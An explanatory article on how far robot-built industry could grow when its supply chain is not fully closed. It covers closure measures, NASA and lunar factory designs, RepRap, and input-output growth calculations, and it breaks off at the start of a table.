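# Robot self-replication when parts of the supply chain are not automated

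## How robots could build robots, and what an incomplete supply chain means

An industrial system is self-replicating when its machines, factories and mines together produce more of every part of the system. Industry today does this only with people working at nearly every step. If robots could take over those steps, the stock of machines could compound, as a population does. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025) that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate. Automating research as well would speed up this change, though automating research alone might not cause it.

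The harder case is a system that makes most but not all of its inputs. Some tasks may still need human labor, or the system may have to get a chip, a chemical or an ore from outside. Researchers disagree about how much such a gap would limit growth.

Serious versions of the idea involve many kinds of machines working together, not a single robot that copies itself. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect these machines to be spread across a set of factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Many would look nothing like a person. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists more fully what the machines would have to do: extract materials, make parts, assemble robots, build new factories and power plants, and produce the chips to train the AI that controls the robots. Engineers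 use the term "closure" for the share of its inputs that such a system makes itself.

### One joint, followed back to the mine

A single robot joint illustrates the length of the supply chain. The module that moves a joint, such as a humanoid's shoulder or knee, is called an actuator. An integrated actuator contains a motor, a reduction gear, an encoder (a sensor that measures position) and control electronics, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. Tesla's Optimus humanoid has 28 actuators in its body and 50 more in its third-generation hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, and actuators make up 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts.

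The motor needs copper wire, thin sheets of electrical steel and permanent magnets, usually made of an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron. Making the magnets requires a mine, a chemical plant that separates neodymium from the other rare-earth metals, a mill that grinds the alloy to powder, a press and a furnace. McKinsey estimates that China accounts for about 69 percent of rare-earth mining and 90 percent of magnet processing and refining.

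An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A gear called a reducer trades speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research institute Epoch AI, counts 20 to 40 reducers in a typical humanoid and finds that these parts come closest to limiting production. Manufacturers make reducers to tolerances of micrometres. Adding capacity for the most compact type, the strain-wave gear, requires special tooling, measuring equipment and a long qualification period.

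Ordinary bearings are much easier to get. The world makes tens of billions a year, and robots would use only a small share of them. Precision bearings come from fewer places; McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* puts China's share of capacity at 40 percent, Japan's at 25 and Germany's at 20. A bearing is mostly hard steel, ground very smooth, and the grinding machine that finishes it needs its own bearings, as well as motors that contain copper. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a technical study by the researcher Damon Binder, traces the supply chain further back: steel requires iron ore, coal and electricity; machinery requires steel, electronics and plastics; and a factory requires concrete, steel and machinery. The joint's encoder and electronics also depend on chip plants.

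The supply chain behind the joint therefore has loops. For example, machine tools contain bearings, which are made with machine tools. A self-replicating system has to include every step of these loops or buy whatever is missing.

### Why a closed chain compounds and today's economy does not

Suppose that machines make every input to other machines, and that each unit of machinery produces *g* units of new machinery per year, net of wear. If the owners reinvest everything, the stock of machinery grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/*g* years. If *g* is 0.69, the stock doubles every year and grows about a thousandfold in ten years. This growth doesn't require new inventions, as long as the machines keep making one another in the right proportions.

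The need for human workers stops industry from multiplying on its own. In the discussion under *the economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, one participant imagines waking to find twice as many factories, trains and mines, but nobody to run the extra ones. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives the same reason for industry's slow growth today. Because extra factories are of little use without workers, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. Most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, and only a small share adds to the capital stock.

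Robots would change this because workers would become another manufactured good. Binder uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly once a year. This assumes that all output is reinvested in growth, which gives the fastest possible steady expansion, known as the von Neumann growth rate. If people consumed half of the output, he finds, doubling would take 20 months.

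These claims are about tonnes, kilowatt-hours and machines. They do not translate directly into gross domestic product (GDP), because prices would change a lot if manufactured goods became very cheap. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same distinction between industrial expansion and GDP growth. It also predicts a gradual start, since people would have to help build the first capable robots.

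### Two rough estimates of the first doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast the number of robots would double at first, given today's physical technology and abundant AI to direct the work. They expect an earlier phase, in which AI directs human workers, to yield a one-time gain of perhaps tenfold. They present the work as a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

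Davidson and Hadshar prefer to estimate how long a factory takes to produce as much value as it is worth. In 2022 US manufacturers added about $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital they held, so at that pace they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they started with. Two years looks optimistic because complex factories often take more than a year to build and human labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. However, automated plants could run day and night, which Davidson and Hadshar think outweighs the labour cost, and better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is about a year or less.

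This division gives only a rough estimate. It assumes new factories sit idle until the whole stock has doubled; if each one started producing immediately, the same ratio would give a doubling time of about 17 months. It also ignores wear, which would lengthen the doubling time. And it covers only manufacturing, whereas a self-replicating system would also have to duplicate its power supply, and Binder singles out electricity generation as slow to expand because it needs so much capital.

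The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock (three times the hours) and performs like a very good worker (twice the output) would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost about $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price is based on existing factories, whose cost the makers spread over many years. If they now spread it over ten years, and the robot stock had to double in one, the factory's share of the price would rise tenfold. Building factories in weeks would also cost far more than building them in a year or two. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and replacing paid engineers and managers with free AI labour lowers it to about a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight.

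Even the paper's summary of the two is loose. The main text gives initial doubling times "on the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". One to three years is a fair reading. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each had periods of doubling about every two years. The whole human economy supplied the inputs for that growth, so it shows how fast factories can multiply a product but is weak evidence of how fast a system could grow if it also had to multiply its own mines.

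Both methods assume that humans no longer do any of the work, and Davidson and Hadshar ignore resource limits for simplicity. They expect later doublings to come faster as makers learn from experience. But they warn that if even one kind of factory or infrastructure improved more slowly than the robots, it could slow the whole process.

### Three kinds of gap

A supply chain can fall short of full automation in several ways, and they behave differently as the system grows.

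One kind of gap is a task that always needs people, such as wiring in present-day factories. A manufacturing engineer in the LessWrong discussion points out that flexible wiring harnesses still have to be installed by hand, while machines can stack and bolt rigid conductors. As long as the task remains, ten times the output requires ten times as many hours of human work on it. The gap can be closed with better robots or by redesigning the product to remove the part that needs manual work. Electric-car makers have already replaced many high-voltage wires with stamped metal parts.

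Another kind of gap is a part or material that must come from outside the system. The post gives semiconductors and rare earths as likely examples. It borrows the word "vitamins" for such inputs, because a body needs vitamins in small amounts and cannot make them. The system's own machines may need no human help, but its growth depends on how fast outsiders can expand their supply and on what the system can offer in exchange. A bought-in chip still depends on the work of the people who made it, so a missing part can hide a missing task elsewhere.

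The remaining gap is rare events that machines cannot handle, such as an unforeseen jam or a bad batch of material. The same engineer describes a process that works 99.99 percent of the time as good. But a station that completes a cycle every ten seconds runs 8,640 cycles a day, so at that reliability it fails nearly once a day, and a line of ten such stations fails almost nine times a day. The human work may take only minutes, but someone has to be within reach to do it, and the line may stand still until they arrive.

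Inputs also differ in whether a machine needs them once, when it is built, or for every hour it runs. A robot needs reducers once, apart from spares, but it needs an operator's attention for as long as it is operating. The same distinction applies to factories. For an industry making 10 million humanoids a year, Denain and Rivière estimate that building the assembly plants would take about 40,000 workers, who could move on once the plants were finished, and that running the plants would take a permanent staff of another 40,000 to 120,000.

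The difference between inputs needed once per robot and inputs needed for every hour of operation matters most when supply is fixed. By Denain and Rivière's count, the world's present output of reducers could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went to robots. Without expansion, the stock of humanoids would grow by half a million a year and, if each lasted ten years, level off at 5 million. Human attention is an hourly input, and it can't be stockpiled, whereas a stockpile of parts can carry a system through several doublings. If a robot runs 8,000 hours a year and needs six minutes of attention per hour, it uses 800 hours of human time a year. A workforce of 100,000 people, each working 2,000 hours a year, could then support 250,000 robots. Any robots beyond that number would stand idle, however cheap they were.

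### Does a small gap stop the growth?

One side of the dispute holds that a few unautomated steps are enough to restrain growth. In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) model production as a set of tasks that substitute poorly for one another. In their model, even infinite output of every task but one leaves total output finite, limited by the task that lags. Using American data to calibrate the model, they project that growth will reach only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the entire economy instead behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last lagging tasks stop limiting output.

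*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds a reason to expect that some of the unautomated links will be physical. Moravec's paradox is the observation that skills people find easy, such as handling objects, are often the hardest for machines. In the paper's model, human labour persists even with unlimited computing power if even one essential physical task cannot be automated at any finite cost. This result depends on the task being essential. The model builds on work by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025), who separates bottleneck work, which growth needs to continue unhindered, from supplementary work, which can stay with people while everything else expands. Restrepo, however, expects advanced AI to automate all of the bottlenecks.

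On the other side, Binder accepts that some tasks may resist automation but argues that this matters less than it seems, because workers freed from other tasks can move into those that remain. If people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. By then, he thinks, engineers will probably have automated the rest. *the economy is a graph not a pipeline* goes further, arguing that the whole economy doesn't have to grow in step. Mines, machine shops and robot plants could expand together and trade for the few things they lack, whatever happened in hospitals or law firms. A reply to the post objects that nearly every industry is within three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire, so a separate machine economy would have to be as large as a big country's before it could stand alone.

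The two camps reach different conclusions but share some of the same arithmetic. The post tries to rebut the claim that automating a fraction *x* of the economy can raise output by at most 1/(1 − *x*). For *x* = 0.95 that limit is 20, the same figure that Binder offers as reassurance. Twentyfold growth takes a little over four doublings, which is between four and five years if output doubles annually and nearly nine if it doubles every two years. Binder expects the remaining tasks to be automated within about that time, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario the last of them take more than three decades.

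## How much of itself a machine system can make

Most engineering work on incomplete self-replication concerns factories in space, where any part the factory cannot make has to arrive by rocket. In the summer of 1980 a NASA study team designed a factory that would land on the Moon, mine the soil and build more of itself. The proceedings, NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), give a simple test of closure. The factory is fully self-replicating only if it can make every component of every machine in it.

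The team applied this test to matter, energy and information. Matter closure means that the system can obtain and process all its materials and make all its parts from them. Energy closure means that it can generate enough power, in the right form, for this work. Information closure means that it can direct the work itself. A lunar factory controlled by operators on Earth would lack information closure even if it made all its own parts. Human supervision is therefore a gap in information closure, while a bought-in chip is a gap in matter closure. A closed system can still take in sunlight and ore from outside, provided its own machines collect them.

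Each machine that a designer adds to fill a gap has parts of its own, and some of those may be new types. Suppose the original factory contains 1,000 types of part, and making each type adds, on average, half a new type to the list. The additions shrink at each round (500, 250, 125 and so on), and the list ends at about 2,000 types. If each type added an average of one or more new types, the list would never end. The NASA team argued that the list can end, since human industry as a whole already makes all its own machines, but added that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set could be.

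A system that can make every type of part must also make enough of each, fast enough to finish the copy on time. *Are self replicating machines feasible* (Ellery, 2016) also includes the tools in the test, so a factory that can cast a gear but has to buy the mould would fail.

### Mass, part types and value

A single percentage for closure can mislead because it depends on what the designer counts. Suppose a machine weighs 1,000 kilograms, contains 400 types of part and is worth $100,000. The system that builds it buys 20 kilograms of chips, sensors and precision bearings, which make up 80 of the part types and cost $40,000. Closure is then 98 percent by mass, 80 percent by part types and 60 percent by value.

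The hardest parts to make are also a small share of the mass in published equipment lists. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) plan a lunar industry that starts with 7.7 tonnes of excavators, chemical plants, printers and robots. The electronics on their list add up to about 0.4 tonnes, or 5 percent of the total. A system that made everything else would be 95 percent closed by mass but would leave out the hardest part of the job. Chip-making needs heavy, high-tech equipment, which Metzger and colleagues expect would take up much of the young industry's resources. The mass of the electronics doesn't indicate how big that equipment would be.

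Space engineers measure by mass because launch costs depend on weight. On Earth freight is cheap, so value is usually a better measure of what a system's imports cost. Counting part types gives a better idea of how much design work remains. A figure such as 95 percent from a lunar study can mislead when applied to an industry on Earth unless the reader knows which measure it uses.

### What an imported tonne is worth

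Let *c* be closure by mass. Each tonne of new factory then contains 1 − *c* tonnes of imports, so one tonne of imports is enough for 1/(1 − *c*) tonnes of factory. That is 10 tonnes at 90 percent closure, 25 tonnes at 96 percent, and 100 tonnes at 99 percent.

This multiplier rises steeply as closure approaches 100 percent. Raising closure from 90 to 91 percent adds about one tonne of factory per imported tonne, while raising it from 98 to 99 percent adds 50. An error of one percentage point matters little for a rough design with low closure but can double or halve the multiplier for a design that is nearly closed.

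A fixed yearly import limits the system to linear growth, however high the multiplier. If the system receives *m* tonnes a year, it can add at most *m*/(1 − *c*) tonnes of factory a year. With 1,000 tonnes of imports a year and 99 percent closure, that is 100,000 tonnes a year, which is 10 percent growth for a factory of 1 million tonnes but only 1 percent once the factory reaches 10 million tonnes. Better closure increases the yearly addition, but growth does not compound unless *c* reaches 100 percent.

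A system that is not fully closed can keep growing exponentially only if its imports grow exponentially too. The NASA team assumed that a 100-tonne factory could produce 100 tonnes of its own kind of machinery in a year. If the factory were 99 percent closed, it would need one tonne of imports for the first doubling and 512 tonnes in the tenth year of annual doubling. Replacing worn-out parts would require additional imports.

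The multiplier is right only if *c* covers everything the system uses, and a count of finished products leaves a lot out. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) contains a calculation for a settlement that imports a 122.8-tonne plant from Earth and eventually makes all of its own products of a certain class, 100 tonnes a year. Coverage is then complete if only finished products are counted, but the plant still needs imports of 10 tonnes a year of process inputs, such as powders, and 6.1 tonnes a year of other support, including replacements for its power system. Continuing imports therefore fall by 84 percent, not 100, and each imported tonne supports about six tonnes of product. The calculation doesn't include the plant copying itself, which would require further imports.

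### What designers claim, and on what basis

Besides the lunar plans, two smaller designs come up often. RepRap is a 3D printer whose designers released its plans for free so that owners could print many of the parts for another one. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) proposes a small spacecraft that would mine asteroids and print the mechanical parts for copies of itself.

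| Design | Size | Closure | Brought from outside | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tonnes | Complete closure as the aim; 90–95% by mass as the cheaper choice | Scarce elements, electronics, bearings, precision instruments | Calculated |
| RepRap, first version | One 3D printer | 48% of parts by number, without fasteners | Fasteners, chips and other parts it could not print | Built and counted |
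| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes at the start; 12–41 tonnes landed in all | 90% of electronics by the third generation, 100% by the sixth | At first robots and electronics, later only chips | Spreadsheet model |
| Borgue and Hein | 70 kg | About 70% by mass | Chips, sensors, solar cells, wiring, lasers if used | Paper design |

Only RepRap's 48 percent comes from a complete machine that was built and inventoried. *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, a study from the University of Bath, describes a first printer that made parts for a second, which then made one of its own parts. The 48 percent excludes fasteners and would be lower with them. The same study projects 67 percent after a redesign, and 94 percent if the printer gains three new tool heads, for resin, a conductive alloy and flexible polymer. RepRap's website gives a figure of 70 percent and says later versions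 will make their own circuits, though not the chips.

RepRap also shows how little closure may matter while outside supplies are plentiful. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, estimated that about 4,500 of the machines had come into existence in two and a half years, which would be about twelve doublings from a single printer. Owners could buy whatever their printers couldn't make, from an economy so large that their purchases would hardly have affected it. Self-copying may not have been the main way the printers spread. As Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016) points out, very few owners ever printed another printer, because a mass-produced one cost much less than printing one.

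The figures for the lunar factory come from a calculation about chemical elements. Using an approach from Robert Freitas, who co-edited the proceedings, the NASA team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of useful output. For each element, this is the element's share of the product, divided by its share of the soil and by the fraction that the chemical plant extracts. Aluminium makes up 6.8 percent of the soil, and the team assumed that the plant would recover 93 percent of it, so a product that is one-tenth aluminium needs only 1.6 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Copper is present at 14 parts per million, so a product that is 1 percent copper needs about 750 kilograms.

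The plant can extract many elements from the same soil, so the scarcest one determines the total. The team ran the calculation for several lists of ingredients:

- **The mix of materials that US industry used in the 1970s**, with 84 elements, would take 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of output for complete closure.
- **A simpler average of US consumption**, with 28 elements, would take 1,631 kilograms.
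- **The team's own factory**, which they designed around 18 elements, would take 45 kilograms.

In all of these cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil were enough to pass 90 percent. The team estimated that the last few percent required roughly ten to a thousand times as much digging, so importing 5 to 10 percent of the mass might be cheaper. The result covers only elements, and a factory with plenty of pure silicon is still far from being able to make parts such as chips. Assuming 93 percent recovery for every element is also a simplification, since some of the 84 elements occur in the soil at only a few parts per billion.

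The proceedings also cite 90 to 96 percent closure, from earlier studies of space manufacturing plants that did not copy themselves. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), a later paper by Metzger alone, gives a figure of 80 percent, apparently for the 100-tonne factory. It adds that a completely closed factory would be heavier because it would need more kinds of manufacturing processes. None of these figures comes from a parts list checked against working machines.

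Metzger and colleagues propose starting with a factory that cannot replicate, to avoid landing a nearly complete one. The first machines make cruder ones from lunar soil, and each later generation makes a wider range of materials and more of its own electronics. Operators on Earth control the robots until the robots can work alone. Engineers have field-tested some of the equipment on Earth, including excavators and plants that extract oxygen from soil, but the growth of the industry has only been modeled in a spreadsheet.

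In that spreadsheet, the share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90 percent in the third generation to 95, 99 and finally 100 percent in the sixth. The team set these shares as targets, so the model can be used to work out what would follow from full closure, but not whether anyone could reach it. In a slow version of the plan, landing 12 tonnes over about 20 years leads to 156 tonnes of machinery, or 13 tonnes for each tonne landed. In a fast version, landing 41 tonnes leads to as much as 40,000, or nearly a thousand for each tonne landed. When the team assumed that chips would never be made on the Moon, the mass of chips to be launched grew exponentially along with the industry. They judged that even these tiny parts would within a few decades become too expensive to launch.

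The fast version also depends on printers that each make half a kilogram of parts an hour. Commercial machines at the time printed 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and at that rate a generation might need ten years to build the next one. The team expected casting parts in printed moulds to be quicker.

Borgue and Hein give the most explicit list of what to bring and what to build. Their probe would carry a stock of chips, sensors and rolled-up solar cells for its copies, and would print structures, antennas and the mechanical parts of the robot arm and printer. They count 47 kilograms out of 70 as replicated, or 67 percent, which they round to 70. Even 67 percent looks too high, because the 47 kilograms include the entire printer and mining module, although by their own list the wiring and the electrical parts of the actuators in those modules would come from Earth.

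Whether this probe is worth launching depends heavily on a few percentage points of closure. A conventional probe without mining or printing equipment would weigh 25 kilograms, while each copy of the self-replicating one uses 23 kilograms of parts from Earth, so each copy saves only 2 kilograms. Borgue and Hein find that the self-replicating design becomes cheaper to launch after about 17 replications at 70 percent closure, but after 7 at 75 percent and 4 at 90 percent. With the unrounded masses, the break-even point would be about 24 probes. Replication stops in any case when the stock of parts runs out.

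*Design and Optimization of a Self-Expanding Lunar Factory* (2025), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, models a factory that would combine high closure with near-term technology. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) goes further, claiming that a lunar system that recycles its chemicals could reach full closure of matter if it also had material from asteroids. Each of the system's 20-tonne modules would draw 2 megawatts, or 100 kilowatts per tonne. This is about twelve times the electrical power per tonne in the plan by Metzger and colleagues, so designers are far from agreeing on what energy closure would take.

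Other published figures are goals. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, quotes the leader of a volunteer project to update the NASA factory. He thinks current robotics would allow a factory designed to make 99 percent of itself by weight, and says the remaining 1 percent would then be a "battle".

### Simpler products and what they cost

Often the easiest way to raise closure is to reduce the range of materials and parts the system needs. The NASA team's factory used 18 elements, compared with 84 in US industry, which cut the amount of soil it had to process for complete closure by a factor of 66. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* makes the general point that closure favours "simplicity over sophistication", with common minerals and materials that can serve several purposes. A designer can also use fewer miniature components or replace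 several kinds of part with one standard kind, so that fewer kinds of machine are needed to make them.

Simplifying the machines makes them perform worse. In the model by Metzger and colleagues, early lunar machines would be made of poor alloys and would have to be 2.5 times as heavy as the originals to be strong enough. One set of equipment makes about 4 kilograms of parts an hour and works 70 percent of the time, so it would need about three and a half months to make the non-electronic parts for a copy of the original quality, but about nine months for the crude version. The first chips made on the Moon would also hold fewer transistors than chips from Earth.

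Extra weight also raises closure by mass without reducing the imports each machine needs. If the crude set contains the same 0.4 tonnes of imported electronics but more than 18 tonnes of other parts, its closure rises from 95 to 98 percent and its import multiplier from about 20 to 48. But a shipment of electronics equips the same number of machines as before, and each machine takes longer to build. A design becomes more independent only when it needs fewer imports per machine or per unit of work, as it would if a simpler controller replaced several chips.

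A simple production method can also limit what the system makes. Borgue and Hein choose a printer that builds parts from metal clay, a mixture of metal powder and binder. The printer weighs 5 kilograms and draws 50 watts, whereas a laser printer for metal powder would weigh more than 100 kilograms and draw a kilowatt. The light printer is much easier to copy, but it cannot make the thin layers needed for solar sails, so the probe would have to bring these from Earth. Printers that can make solar cells and electronics exist, but they are also complex and weigh more than 100 kilograms. Adding one to raise the probe's closure would more than double the probe's mass, and the new printer would itself contain parts that the probe cannot make.

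## Growth when one input cannot be reproduced

A closure percentage does not determine how fast a system can grow. Two factories that each make 95 percent of their own parts will expand at different speeds if one needs twice as much equipment for the same output. Economists can calculate the growth rate with input-output analysis, a method that Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s to trace what every industry needs from every other. For a fully closed system, the method gives the fastest possible growth rate. Adding one input that the system cannot make provides a simple case for studying how a gap affects growth.

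### Recipes and surplus

The calculation starts from a table, *A*, in which each column lists what one industry uses up to make a unit of its product. If *x* lists the outputs of all the industries, producing them uses up *Ax*. The surplus, *x* − *Ax*, can go to consumption, repairs or growth.

An imaginary economy makes two products, steel and machines. Building a machine takes 4 tonnes of steel, and making each tonne uses up rollers, cutters and other tooling equal to one-twentieth of a machine. Making the steel for one machine therefore uses up a fifth of a machine, so the economy has a net gain of four-fifths of a machine for every one it builds.

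If a tonne of steel used up a quarter of a machine instead, each new machine would cost a whole machine and there would be no surplus. Anything worse than that, and the economy would run down its tooling even if it worked without pause. David Hawkins and Herbert Simon gave the general test. For two goods, the Hawkins-Simon condition is that neither uses up a full unit of itself directly, and that

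(1 − *a*₁₁)(1 − *a*₂₂) > *a*₁₂ × *a*₂₁

where *a*₁₂ is the amount of good 1 that goes into a unit of good 2. In the example the left side is 1 and the right side is 4 × 0.05, or 0.2, so the economy passes. With more goods, every square block that starts in the top left corner of *I* − *A* must have a positive determinant (*I* is the matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere). In economic terms, making a unit of any good must take less than one unit of that same good, counting all the indirect uses.

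### From a surplus to a growth rate

The recipes leave out equipment. A steelworks needs furnaces to run, but it doesn't use them up the way it uses up coke. A second table, *K*, lists the equipment each industry must hold per unit of yearly output, and a third, *D*, lists how much of that equipment wears out in a year.

Suppose that producing a tonne of steel a year takes a tenth of a machine, producing one machine a year takes 0.6 of a machine, and 10 percent of machines wear out each year. An economy with 100,000 machines can put 40,000 in steelworks and 60,000 in machine shops. The steelworks make 400,000 tonnes a year, just enough for the shops to build 100,000 machines. Of these, 20,000 become tooling for the steelworks and 10,000 replace worn-out machines. The other 70,000 add to the stock, which grows by 70 percent a year. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, the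 stock doubles in 0.69/0.7 years, or about one year.

Putting more of the machines in steelworks would only pile up steel that the shops couldn't use. The fastest growth requires the right proportions, and an economy that has them can keep them as it expands. In symbols, steady growth at rate *g* means

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

so that output covers what the industries use up, what wears out, and the new equipment. Rearranging gives

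(*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*Kx* = (1/*g*)*x*

An eigenvector of a matrix is a set of proportions that the matrix scales without changing, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For an economy of this kind, a standard theorem guarantees one largest eigenvalue whose eigenvector has positive amounts of every good. In the example, that eigenvalue is 1.43 and its eigenvector is 4 tonnes of steel to one machine. The growth rate is 1/1.43, or 0.70.

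An economy can pass the Hawkins-Simon test and still not grow. If every industry needed eight times as much equipment, 100,000 machines would build only 12,500 a year. Of those, 2,500 would go to tooling and the other 10,000 would replace worn-out machines.

The mathematician John von Neumann solved the general problem in the 1930s. *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (Neumann 1971), a reprint of that work, describes goods made "in the first place from each other", in processes that may be circular. Several processes can make the same good, and the solution includes which ones the economy will use. Von Neumann assumed that natural resources and labour could expand without limit. In 1960, the economist Michio Morishima extended the model by making paid labour a necessary input to every process (HET Website, *Von Neumann System with Consumption*). The workforce then has to grow as fast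 as output, so the economy can reach von Neumann's growth rate only if machines do the work.

### What the US tables give

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this calculation to 398 US industries, using government tables for 2017, the latest year published in this detail. The tables record purchases in dollars, but Binder argues that they are detailed enough for the dollar figures to closely track physical quantities such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours.

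To automate the workforce, Binder adds two industries, robots and computing, and gives every other industry enough of both to replace its employees. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and runs around the clock, doing the work of about four people who each earn $70,000 a year. The computing comes from data centres, where a server with eight AI chips, together with its share of the building, cooling and power supply, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers. Each dollar of yearly wages for physical work therefore requires about 10 cents' worth of robots and 5 cents' worth of computing equipment.

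At these prices replacing labour hardly slows growth. The result depends much more on how many hours plants run, as the yearly growth rates show:

| Costs included (each row adds to the one above) | Plants run as now | Emergency operation | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
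| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The emergency column uses a Census Bureau survey of how much plants could produce in a wartime mobilisation, working day and night with realistic stops for maintenance. After all the deductions, output in that column doubles in 1.2 years. In the last column, plants run without stopping and output doubles in nine months. Binder expects the doubling time of a robot economy to fall between the two.

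Delays slow growth because the materials in a half-finished factory cannot yet help make more machines. If every machine in the steel economy, replacements included, took six months to enter service, growth would fall from 70 to about 52 percent a year. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Because materials arrive throughout construction, he counts the average wait as half the construction time, so six months corresponds to a building that takes a year.

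The prices of robots and computing are uncertain. The computing figure depends on an estimate of the human brain's processing power, which has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing workers took ten times as much computing, growth in emergency operation would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, before the deductions for mining and delays. The allowance for energy may also be too small. In a separate calculation, Binder replaces fossil fuels with solar panels and four hours of battery storage at the costs he projects for 2030. Growth drops from 0.79 to 0.45, well below the 0.70 in the table, even though four hours of storage would not last the night.

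In the fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent today, and construction makes up about 20 percent, compared with 5. Robots themselves make up only 1.4 percent. Binder expects the US to take several years to approach this mix.

He also repeated the calculation for 18 OECD countries, assuming that labour is free and plants run as they do now. If we exclude Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures he considers unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The average is 0.54, at which output would double in 1.3 years. The result therefore applies beyond American industry. But all 18 calculations assume full automation, so their agreement is not evidence that machines can do all the work.

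The most important assumption for an incomplete supply chain is full automation. In the model, a robot or a computer can take over every task at a known price, and the economy can make more of every good it needs. The 0.59 is therefore an upper limit on growth in a closed system, before anyone consumes part of the output. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post introducing an interview with Binder, Grilo (2026) judges that Binder's analyses establish that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. Binder calls the estimate conservative because it leaves out better technology and production methods designed for robots. Those would raise the limit, whereas a gap in the supply chain would keep the economy from reaching it. The calculation does not include his argument that freed workers could fill such a gap.

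### Payback times by industry

The matrix (*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*K* can also help identify the industries that limit growth. Each entry is the total amount of one good that the economy must produce to add a unit of yearly capacity in a given industry. On the diagonal, the good is the industry's own product, and Binder calls these entries payback times.

In the steel economy, adding capacity for one more tonne of steel a year takes a tenth of a machine. Allowing for tooling and wear, the economy has to build about 0.14 machines to supply that tenth, which takes 0.57 tonnes of steel. New steel capacity therefore takes 0.57 years to produce the steel used to build it, and the same calculation gives 0.86 years for machine shops. These times limit growth to 1/0.57, or 175 percent a year, for steel output and 117 percent for machine output. The economy as a whole grows at only 70 percent a year because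 it has to expand both at once.

The figures for US industry in *The AI Industrial Explosion* are much shorter:

| Industry | Payback time, present technology | Payback time, all-electric with solar |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
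| Growth of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |

The overall rate of 1.15 a year is higher than the 0.79 above, partly because Binder now leaves out offices and other capital that serves only human workers. It is still far below what any single payback time would permit. Oil and gas, with a payback time of 41 days, could grow at a rate of about 9 a year. A steelworks needs little steel compared with what it makes, but it also needs buildings, motors and electricity, which a payback time leaves out. An economy can therefore take seven months to double even when many of its industries have short payback times.

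With solar power, the growth of the solar industry nearly determines how fast the whole economy can grow. A payback time of 19 months limits growth to 0.64 a year, and the whole economy reaches 0.48. Better engineering could raise this limit. Binder sketches a system of thin plastic solar sheets and iron-air batteries, built to last only a year, which could double in weeks but relies on solar cells that no one yet makes at scale. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but robots, vehicles and chips might not, because their supply chains are longer and harder to estimate from basic physics.

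An input that the economy can't make has an infinite payback time, because no amount of production adds to its supply. It therefore limits long-run growth to zero, however cheap or small it is.

### One part from outside

Suppose every machine in the steel economy, but not the tooling, needs one part that the economy can't make, and outsiders supply a million of these parts a year. If the economy starts with 100,000 machines, it installs 80,000 more in its first year at the starting rate, 70,000 as additions and 10,000 as replacements. This uses 8 percent of the supply, so the economy grows as fast as if it were closed.

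The limit takes effect when the economy can install a million machines a year. If it adds 80 new machines a year for every 100 in service, it reaches that rate after about 3.6 years, with a stock of 1.25 million. Installations then stay at a million a year, while wear removes a tenth of the growing stock each year. Half of the new machines are replacements when the stock reaches 5 million, and all of them are at 10 million, where growth stops.

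| Years from the start | Machines if the part were unlimited | Machines with a million parts a year | Growth rate with the limit |
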